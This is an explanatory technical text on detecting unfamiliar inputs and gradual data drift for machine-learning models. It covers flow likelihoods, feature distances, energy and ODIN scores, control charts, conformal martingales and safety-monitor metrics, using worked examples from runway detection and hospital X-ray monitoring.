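A generative model learns a probability density p(x) for whole inputs, so it seems to offer a direct test of whether an image is unfamiliar. One type, the normalizing flow, converts each input x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length by steps that it can reverse. It learns to make the vectors follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of the input is then

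log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. A detector would reject inputs whose density is below a threshold.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained a flow called Glow on one set of images and measured the likelihood of another in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood:

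| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the flow gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. The gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 0.1 for flows on the first pair, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score wouldn't help in general, because a flow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

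The explanation lies partly in how varied the two sets of images are. Kim and Yoon start from an existing formula for the difference in average log-likelihood between familiar images P and unfamiliar images Q:

difference = D(Q) − D(P) + H(Q) − H(P).

D measures how badly the model fits each set of images, and H is the set's entropy. Suppose the model fits the familiar images perfectly, so D(P) = 0, and the unfamiliar ones badly, with D(Q) = 500. If the entropies are 3,000 for the familiar images and 2,000 for the simpler unfamiliar ones, the difference is 500 + 2,000 − 3,000 = −500. The model therefore assigns the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood on average, even though it fits the familiar ones perfectly.

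A flow can assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers and still never generate one, much as a biased coin can have a most likely sequence that never comes up in practice. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there is only one such sequence and an enormous number with about 60 heads, so in practice the tosses never come up all heads.

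*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to images. The chance of generating an image from some region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume. Simple images can vary in fewer ways, so the density around them can form a very high but very thin peak. The method estimates the number of directions in which an image could vary under the model, and accepts the image only if both this number and the likelihood are high. It matched or exceeded the best earlier results for the same generative models.

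An earlier remedy rejects inputs whose likelihood is too low or too high compared with the training data, so it would reject the 100 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports a case where this can't work. For a flow trained on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of the faces and of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value, so no pair of limits could separate them.

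Generative models also take a lot of computation, since the system has to run a large extra network for every input, sometimes many times. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes them as worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than dedicated discriminative models, which learn to tell categories apart. It therefore makes sense for a developer who already has a trained classifier to try the classifier's internal values first.

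### Distances between internal features

Before a classifier computes its logits, it converts the input into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same category usually have similar features. A detector can store the features of training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them.

One method applies the Mahalanobis distance to features instead of image properties. The developer computes the mean feature vector μ_c for each category c, and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread around those means. The score for an input with features h is its distance to the nearest mean:

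score = min over c of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)).

This method is fast and needs little memory, because the system stores only one vector per category and one matrix. But the method assumes that each category forms a single cloud of roughly the same shape. If a category contains two different designs of stop sign, its mean may fall in an empty region between them. The matrix is also hard to estimate from a small dataset, because with 512 features it has 131,328 separate entries.

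The k-nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume any shape. It usually scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by its distance to the kth nearest stored training example:

score = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖.

If the three nearest examples are at distances of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the input looks familiar with k = 1 but strange with k = 3. A larger k protects the detector against a single odd or mislabelled training image, but it can also make the detector reject inputs from categories with fewer than k examples. The European sign with three training images would have this problem with k = 10.

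The memory and computation required depend on the size of the stored set. A million examples with 512 features each take about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and an exhaustive search needs about half a billion multiplications per input. Developers can store only a sample of the examples or use an approximate search, but either may miss the true nearest neighbours.

A box monitor is simpler. For every feature j, it stores the lowest value lⱼ and the highest value uⱼ found in training, and accepts an input if

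lⱼ ≤ hⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j.

Dario and colleagues used this method on their runway detector. They took the logits for each runway the detector found in the training images, kept only those from correct detections, divided them into groups, and fitted a box to each group. The boxes therefore describe how the model behaves when it detects runways correctly, which is closer to the model scope than to the training distribution. For this reason, Dario and colleagues classify monitors that use internal values or outputs as monitors of the model scope, since an alarm may come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

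Checking whether an input falls inside a box takes two comparisons per feature, so it adds almost no delay. However, a single extreme training value can stretch the box, and its corners may contain no training data, as with separate ranges of operating conditions. Using more, smaller boxes reduces the empty space but causes more false alarms.

All these methods can miss unfamiliar inputs because a classifier learns features that help separate its own categories and may ignore everything else. If a sign detector distinguishes speed limits by their digits alone, a sign with familiar digits but an unfamiliar border can have ordinary features. Damaged inputs can also go undetected. Under the strongest random noise, the runway detector was wrong on about 82% of the images, and the box monitor rejected fewer than 6% of those.

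### Energy and ODIN

Other detectors need only the logits. The energy score restores information that softmax discards, namely how high the logits are overall. For logits z₁ to z_K and temperature T, it is

E = −T × log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)),

using the natural logarithm. A high energy means a strange input. Compare two sets of logits at T = 1:

| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Top softmax probability | Energy |
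|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 9.39 | 0.79 | −2.24 |
| (12, 10, 10) | about 206,800 | 0.79 | −12.24 |

With a threshold of −5, the energy detector rejects the first input and accepts the second. If familiar inputs usually produce logits around 10, the first input probably activated the network only weakly.

The computation takes almost no time, but the score has no natural scale. Ordinary classifier training adjusts only the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if 10 is added to every logit. The overall level of the logits is therefore partly a by-product of training, and a threshold that works for one network can be useless for another, even one trained on the same data. The detector also fails when a strange input produces unusually large features, because the logits can then be high and the energy low. ReAct reduces this risk by capping each feature at a limit, chosen from the training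 data, before the network computes its logits.

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", changes the softmax score in two ways. First, it uses a very high temperature, often 1,000. At that temperature, the top probability is approximately

1/K + (highest logit − mean logit) / (K × T),

so the ranking depends on how far the highest logit is above the average. This can reverse the order of two inputs. At T = 1, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.79 and logits of (4, 3, −7) give 0.73, because the second input has a close rival. At T = 1,000 the second scores higher, since its top logit is 4 above the mean and the other's is only 1.3 above. ODIN still can't distinguish (2, 0, 0) from (12, 10, 10), which have the same gap.

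Second, ODIN changes every pixel of the input slightly, in the direction that raises the confidence:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log p(x)),

where p(x) is the top probability, ∇ₓ gives its slope with respect to each pixel, and ε is a small step. It then runs the model again on x′ and uses the new top probability as the score. The method relies on confidence rising more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, which is an observed tendency and doesn't always hold.

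Computing the slope requires a backward pass through the network, which typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. ODIN also needs two forward passes, so it takes about four times the computation of the model alone. The DLR person detector processed up to 15 images a second on the drone's computer, so a similar model with ODIN might process fewer than four. Developers also have to choose ε and T. If they tune these values on examples of OOD inputs, the detector may work well for those examples and worse for others.

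### Images that contain many objects

The methods above give one score per input, which suits a classifier that labels whole images. An object detector, however, may find nine ordinary cars and one unfamiliar machine in the same picture, and a score averaged over the whole image can easily hide the machine.

Cima and colleagues suggest dividing the raw image into regions and measuring brightness, contrast and entropy in each. This suits their system for detecting other aircraft, which might appear anywhere in the image. A patch of glare that barely changes the average brightness of the whole image would stand out in its own region. But using more regions increases the chance of a false alarm.

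For the other methods, the system can compute a score for each detected object from that object's features or logits. Many detectors don't use softmax. YOLO-type detectors, including the one in the runway study, typically use each category's logit z to compute a separate probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and these probabilities need not add up to 1. For such detectors, a common replacement for the energy score is −Σ log(1 + exp(zᵢ)). Softmax would be useless with a single category, as in the runway study, because it would always give 100%.

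The developer then has to turn the scores into a decision. If the system rejects the whole image whenever one object looks strange, false alarms add up, as they do when a monitor combines several checks. Rejecting only the strange object keeps the rest of the image usable, but the system still needs a way to handle that object, because ignoring it would be dangerous if it were in the road.

Dario and colleagues note that few OOD methods exist for object detection, and name three. VOS models each category's features as a normal distribution, picks unlikely points from it as artificial outliers, and trains the network to separate them from real objects. SIREN trains the network to group each category's features around one direction, which makes distances between features more informative. SAFE takes features from layers that react strongly to unusual inputs and trains a small extra network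 on them to distinguish clean images from altered ones.

These scores don't exist for objects the detector misses. During training, the detector learned to treat everything unlabeled as background, which may have included the kinds of objects that are now unfamiliar. If it mistakes an overturned trailer for part of the road, it draws no box, and a per-object monitor has nothing to check. A monitor for the raw image or an independent sensor such as radar might still react.

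### Vision-language and large language models

A vision-language model learns from a huge number of captioned pictures to convert each picture and its caption into similar vectors. Developers can then describe familiar categories in words, without training a new detector.

For each category name, the system computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the name's vector and the image's vector. It then applies softmax to sᵢ/τ, where τ is a small temperature such as 0.01, and uses the highest probability as the score. As with ordinary softmax, the probabilities of the listed categories sum to 1 even when the image belongs to none of them. Developers can therefore add names of things outside those categories and measure how much probability the original categories still receive.

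Suppose a picture of a Chinese sign has a similarity of 0.25 to "European speed limit sign" and 0.20 to "European stop sign". With only those two names and τ = 0.01, the speed limit sign gets a probability of 99.3%. If the list also contains "Chinese traffic sign", with a similarity of 0.30, the two European names together get only 0.7%. The result depends on whether someone thought to include a suitable name. A large language model can generate hundreds of names in advance, including names of objects that engineers might forget.

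In one part of their work, Kim and Yoon show that a general-purpose network can contribute a great deal to detection even without text. To correct the likelihood score, they used features from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs to compare each input with stored familiar images. Before giving the input to the flow, they added random noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ) × α, where λ is the highest cosine similarity to a stored image and α sets the strength. An input with a similarity of 0.5 therefore gets noise with five times the standard deviation of one with 0.9. Noise raises entropy and lowers the likelihood, so less familiar inputs get lower likelihoods.

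Kim and Yoon tested this method on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and it consistently put the likelihoods in the expected order. It worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, so the useful information must have come from the pretrained network's similarity measure. A developer might therefore do nearly as well by setting a threshold on the similarity itself, which would also require less computation.

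Large language models that accept images can also answer questions about a scene, such as whether a road worker is directing traffic. This could help with operating conditions that people define by meaning rather than by a measurable range. But the answer is generated text, so it has the calibration problems described in the previous section, and the model may give different answers about the same picture when the question changes slightly.

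Delay limits where a vehicle can use these models. The vision-language score needs one pass through the image network, because the system can compute the vectors for the names beforehand. That pass may run on board if the network is small enough. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If an answer takes 2 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m in that time. Such a model would be too slow to decide whether to brake for an object ahead, but it could still check conditions that change slowly or search recorded drives overnight for scenes missing from the training data.

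Pretraining also makes test results hard to interpret. A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen many of the categories, and perhaps the exact images, that researchers use as "unfamiliar" test data. Recognising a Chinese sign is useful if the aim is to keep a European car away from Chinese signs. But success on that test is weak evidence that the model will detect a sign that a highway authority introduces next year, because it may have no name or examples for the new sign.

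A better test uses images of things that first appeared after the pretrained model's data cutoff, or private recordings that were never online. Developers should repeat the test whenever they replace the pretrained model, since the new model's training data may include the old test set. The pretrained model may also recognize objects that were absent from the training data of the car's own detector, so the system has to compare each input with the detector's training data, not the pretrained model's. Kim and Yoon's method does this with stored images.

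## Detecting gradual change over many inputs

Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray scanner with one that produces slightly brighter images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average brightness rises from 0.500 to 0.515, while individual images vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. A monitor that rejected the most extreme 5% of the old images will reject about 5.3% of the new ones, too small a difference to notice. But the average of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a rise of 0.015 stands out.

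A change in the patient mix can be just as hard to see, because each X-ray still looks like thousands in the training data. If the model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 15% of those over 65, its overall error rate rises from 9% to 11% when the share of older patients goes from 40% to 60%.

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose checking a recent window of inputs as well as the current one. They argue that one wrong answer shouldn't cause an accident in a well-designed system, but that a model that keeps failing leaves more time for a second fault. They report results only for checks on the current input.

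### Comparing a recent window with reference data

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference set of familiar ones. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. A hospital might raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%.

For a single number per image, such as brightness, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test computes the share of images at or below each value in both sets and takes the largest gap between the two shares. The new scanner creates a true gap of about 6 percentage points. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed about 19 points with 100 images in each set, but only about 2 points with 10,000. The test would therefore usually miss the new scanner with 100 images and almost certainly detect it with 10,000.

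For several numbers per image, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures how similar two images are with a kernel, the kind of function used earlier to build an ODD from records:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, the result is 0.06. To test whether 0.06 is unusually large, the software pools the two sets and splits them at random many times. If 9 of 999 random splits give at least 0.06, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

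Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an early comparison of such tests. They simulated shifts in handwritten digits and in the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and tried several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. The best method overall used a classifier's ten softmax probabilities, with a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the method required a p-value below 0.5% on at least one of them. It detected these shares of the shifts:

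| Simulated shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Strong shifts | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Only 10% of images affected | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Images of one category removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The shift in the last row is the closest to a change in patient mix, because all the remaining images are ordinary. It was also among the hardest to detect.

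### A hospital's X-rays during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) later tested these methods on real changes, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The researchers adapted an existing classifier to recognise 14 findings and monitored it in several ways. One monitor combined autoencoder features with the classifier's outputs and compared them using MMD. It detected both the start and the end of the first wave, but with a delay.

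The classifier's average AUROC, which here measures how well it ranks patients with a finding above those without, stayed about the same throughout, so a hospital tracking only that number would have missed the change in its patients. The average can also hide changes in individual diagnoses. When the researchers simulated a different mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for single findings changed more.

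The monitor's sensitivity depended on which patients became more common. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. It also needed many images. With 500 in each set, no simulated increase in the share of men brought the p-value below 0.1, but with 4,000, a 40% increase brought it below 0.05. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect that many.

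Testing more often isn't enough by itself, because each test can raise a false alarm. A hospital that runs an independent test every day at the 5% level will get one every 20 days on average.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. Factories have long used them to monitor production. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts for hospitals, with limits set to detect important changes as early as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

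The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would not be alarming on their own:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k).

Here xᵢ is the new value, μ₀ is the normal mean, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The sum starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a limit h. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the values. A second sum, with μ₀ − k − xᵢ in place of xᵢ − μ₀ − k, detects falls in the mean.

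Suppose the hospital averages the brightness of 100 images a day, so that σ is 0.01, and starts using the new scanner on day 2. Measured in standard deviations from the normal mean, the values might be as follows, with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Day | Value | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, replaced by 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
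| 4 | 1.9 | 1.5 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.9 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 4.6 (alarm) |

No single value reaches 2, but the sum passes the limit on the fifth day with the new scanner. The time from a change to the alarm is the detection delay. The average time to a false alarm is how long the chart runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. For independent, normally distributed values and a rise of 1.5σ, like that of the new scanner, the upper sum has approximately these averages:

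| Limit h | Days to a false alarm | Days to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 120 | 3.7 |
| 4σ | 340 | 4.7 |
| 5σ | 940 | 5.7 |

Each step up in the limit adds one day of delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. A simpler chart raises an alarm whenever one day's value is more than 3σ above the mean. It would take about 15 days to detect the same rise and would raise a false alarm about every 740 days, so the CUSUM with a limit of 5σ detects the rise sooner and raises fewer false alarms.

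These figures also depend on knowing the normal mean. If the hospital's estimate is half a standard deviation too low, the average time to a false alarm at h = 4σ falls from about 340 days to 27. Inputs may also vary in regular patterns, for example if weekend patients differ from weekday ones, so it may be better to compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

### Control charts for radiology images

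Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and two universities tested this approach on medical scans in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024). They used a neural network to convert each image to features, because simple statistics such as the mean and spread of the pixels couldn't separate chest X-rays from other scans. They then computed the cosine similarity between each image's features and the average features of the training images, and charted its daily average.

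Their simulated hospital received 100 images a day for 60 days. Up to 1% of the images were unfamiliar in the first month, and the share rose on day 31:

| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | New share | CUSUM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | CT slices in other directions | 3–5% | Alarm after two days |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 2–4% | Alarm on the day of the change |
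| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 3–5% | Alarm within a day, with earlier false alarms |

On the CT data, a chart with 3σ limits on each daily average raised an alarm on day 34, but most later averages stayed within the limits. Someone looking at the chart could have dismissed that alarm as chance.

The children's X-rays show why it helps to combine many images. The test on single images detected 85.4% of the children's images and wrongly rejected 14.9% of the adult images. On a day with 4 images from children and 96 from adults, it would correctly flag three or four and wrongly flag about 14. Staff could hardly use those individual alarms, but the daily average still revealed the change.

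The study is a proof of concept and tested sudden rather than gradual changes. For the CT task, the researchers had trained the feature network on examples of the unfamiliar slices, which a hospital wouldn't have for an unexpected change. Zamzmi and colleagues note that the method can't identify the cause of a drift. The children's images came from a different dataset, so the drift detected may have come partly from the hospital or its equipment instead of the patients' age.

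### Betting against exchangeability

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Conformal test martingales can limit the chance of ever raising one. They use the nonconformity scores and exchangeability assumption from conformal prediction, covered earlier.

The system scores each new image and computes a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. It breaks ties at random. If the 200th image has the second-highest score, its p-value is 2/200, or 0.01. When the images are exchangeable, every p-value is equally likely, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the p-values are also independent.

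The system then bets that the p-values will be too low. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after every image by a number that depends on the p-value. One possible multiplier is 0.5/√p, which averages exactly 1 if all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The bet is then fair, and the capital has no tendency to rise on average. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. Here are six steps:

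| p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.16 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.64 | 0.625 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 122.1 |

An alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives as

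P(capital ever reaches C) ≤ 1/C.

To see why, imagine 1,000 hospitals that each start with 1 and stop betting if they reach 100. Because the bets are fair, the hospitals' expected total can't exceed 1,000, so on average at most ten can reach 100.

The 1% limit requires exchangeability for the whole life of the monitor. Hospital data can violate this assumption even when nothing is wrong, because pneumonia is more common in winter and several images in a row may come from one patient. The developer must also fix the alarm level in advance and choose each bet before seeing the next p-value. If the monitored model updates itself and also produces the scores, its updates can change the scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far the exchangeability assumption can be relied on in that case.

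The method can also be slow to raise an alarm. The capital usually shrinks on ordinary images, even though a few large wins keep its average at 1. With the multiplier above, it typically falls to about 4 billionths after 100 ordinary images, and it would have to recover before an alarm was possible. More cautious bets shrink it more slowly. A hospital could reset the capital to 1 every month, but if each month allows up to a 1% chance of a false alarm, a year allows up to 12%. Very gradual drift is also hard to detect, because each new image joins the set used to rank later ones, and the changed images come to look normal.

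The alarm level is slightly stricter than necessary. To keep the chance of a false alarm within 5%, Ville's inequality gives a level of 20, while simulations in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gave about 18.7 for one conformal test. The level can be 11.2 if monitoring stops after 200 observations, but the chance of a false alarm exceeds 5% if monitoring continues at that level.

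### Shifts without harm and harm without a shift

All three methods detect changes in inputs, but these changes may not affect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. They correctly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the training 6s lean slightly to the right.

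A network's features can change without affecting its output. For example, if the output is the first feature minus the second, adding 3 to both leaves the output the same, but a monitor on the features may raise an alarm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes for two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each has 1,024 features and 18 outputs, so the features can change in many ways that have no effect on the outputs. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm for all six of the constructed changes, while a test on the five outputs they studied raised none.

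They also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature test detected 97% of these cases and the output test 52%. They measured harm by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The average change in the classifiers' probabilities predicted this rise with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a simple guess based on the average harm from the other types of alteration. But the change in probabilities was worse than the simple guess at predicting a loss of AUROC, so a hospital first has to decide which kind of error matters to it.

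Both classifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. Two other networks that passed this minimum gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. The hospital then opens a follow-up clinic, and the true risk falls to 10%. Patients' records at discharge look the same as before, so the model still predicts 20%, which is now double the true risk. This is a concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. A monitor that tracks only the model's inputs or outputs can't detect it, however many patients it observes.

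### Late and missing labels

Detecting such a change requires the outcomes, which the hospital learns late. If the model predicts returns within 30 days, the first complete outcomes arrive after 30 days, and the hospital needs enough of them to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose it discharges 20 patients a day and the model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. Among 200 patients, the error rate typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance, so the hospital would probably notice a rise of 5 points. Collecting those outcomes takes 10 days of discharges and then 30 days of waiting. By then, the model will have assessed 800 patients at the higher error rate.

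Some labels never become available. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 scans, and follow-up tests confirm disease in 80 of those patients. If nobody tests the other 900, the hospital knows that 80% of the alerts were right, but not how many sick patients the model missed. The model found 89% of the sick patients if it missed 10, but only 62% if it missed 50. Treatment can also make a correct alert look false in the records, because doctors who act on the alert may prevent the complication it predicted.

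Software can produce labels from doctors' written reports, but Kore and colleagues warn that the same drift can make those labels less accurate. A hospital that can't afford to label everything can use an input alarm to decide when to pay experts for new labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having the experts label the images that look most typical of the shift, then checking the model against those labels. In their experiments, labeling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred images gave a good estimate of accuracy after the shift.

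## How well monitors catch real errors

Developers who test a monitor before release usually have the correct answers, whereas a hospital may wait a month to learn whether its model was right. The developers can therefore count how many of the model's errors the monitor rejects. Many research papers instead report how well the monitor separates familiar test images from images from another source.

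### What a perfect detector would miss

To find out how much this difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate rejecting all the OOD images and accepting all the familiar ones. They used models with two network designs, trained on three popular collections of small images, and paired each collection with nine OOD sets, which gave 54 scenarios. Three of the nine sets contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a model fail.

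In most scenarios with new categories, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the missed errors were on familiar images. These scenarios should suit the detector best, since a model is always wrong about a category it wasn't trained on. The detector missed a larger share of errors in the scenarios with altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

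The 7% would probably be much higher in operation, because test sets contain so many OOD images. Suppose a model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 familiar images and on all 1,000 images from new categories. A perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If the system receives only ten new-category images for every 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector catches 10 of 70 errors, or 14%.

With altered images, someone also has to decide how much alteration makes an image OOD. One of the models was right on 94% of the original images, 80% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of 2, 55% at a factor of 3 and 38% at a factor of 4. If a factor of 2 counts as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects four right answers for every wrong one at that brightness.

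Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, first as detectors of OOD inputs and then as detectors of model errors, and got different rankings. A box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs, so a developer choosing from published OOD scores could easily have overlooked it. It was also the most cautious of the six, so it may have caught more errors simply because it rejected more inputs. The team improved it slightly by building the boxes without training images that the model had misclassified, since these can stretch the boxes. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at 68%.

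### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The same four researchers proposed three metrics for monitors in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the simplest case, each metric is a share of all inputs:

| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | Safety gain | Availability cost |
| Monitor accepts | Residual hazard | Usable output |

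Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of inputs that the monitor rejects. Whatever uses the model's output also depends on a fourth number, the error rate among accepted answers:

error among accepted = residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost).

A low residual hazard alone is weak evidence that a monitor detects errors well. A monitor that rejects every input has no residual hazard. One that rejects half of all inputs at random halves the residual hazard, but the answers it accepts are wrong as often as before.

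### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used these metrics to test their runway detector with three monitors. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone. The OOD monitor checked four image properties, including brightness. The model-scope monitor was a box monitor on the detector's logits. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the detector's training data.

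Each image showed one runway. The researchers counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%, or drew an extra box. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (The paper also reports a recall of 0.781, which would mean missing 21.9% of the runways, so the two figures don't quite agree.)

In this table, the last two columns follow from the published metrics:

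| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
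| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues stress that each monitor catches errors that the others miss. But the combination rejected about 41% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 0.120. Most of the improvement therefore came from the number of images rejected. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%.

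The model-scope monitor alone gave most of that benefit, with an error rate of about 18.1%, while rejecting only about 11% of the images. The ODD and model-scope monitors together did as well as all three. Adding the OOD monitor to that pair rejected another 13% of the images. The model got about 18% of those wrong, the same share as among all the images the pair accepted, so on this test set the OOD monitor's extra rejections were no better than random ones.

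The availability cost makes the ODD monitor look slightly worse than it would be in use. It includes correct answers rejected outside the landing cone, where the system isn't supposed to operate but where about a fifth of the test images came from. If an aircraft stayed inside the cone, the monitor would reject no correct answers, but it would also catch no errors. The detector was wrong on 19.6% of the images inside the cone, compared with 22.4% of those outside. The DLR drone's limits on altitude, speed and camera angle separated good images from bad ones much more clearly, though the researchers had deliberately flown it far outside those limits.

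Inside the cone, the OOD and model-scope monitors together rejected about a quarter of the images and caught about a third of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The error rate is at least as serious a problem, since the model was wrong on more than one in six of the images the monitors accepted.

These results apply to one small detector, trained on images of 22 runways and judged by a strict standard. A better detector would make fewer errors, and those errors might be easier or harder for a monitor to catch. The experiment is weak evidence about monitors in general, but it shows why a developer should report the share of images rejected alongside any fall in residual hazard.

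### The same monitors on damaged images

The researchers also made 15 altered versions of the test set, using five kinds of damage at three strengths. Under medium Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value at random, the detector was wrong on 60% of the images. The OOD monitor left no residual hazard, but only because it rejected every image, including the 40% the detector got right. It also rejected every image in four of the other 14 versions.

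Rejecting everything may be the right response to a camera that noisy, but it is harder to justify in fog. With the strongest simulated fog, the OOD monitor rejected about 95% of all images, although the detector was still right on about 71% of them.

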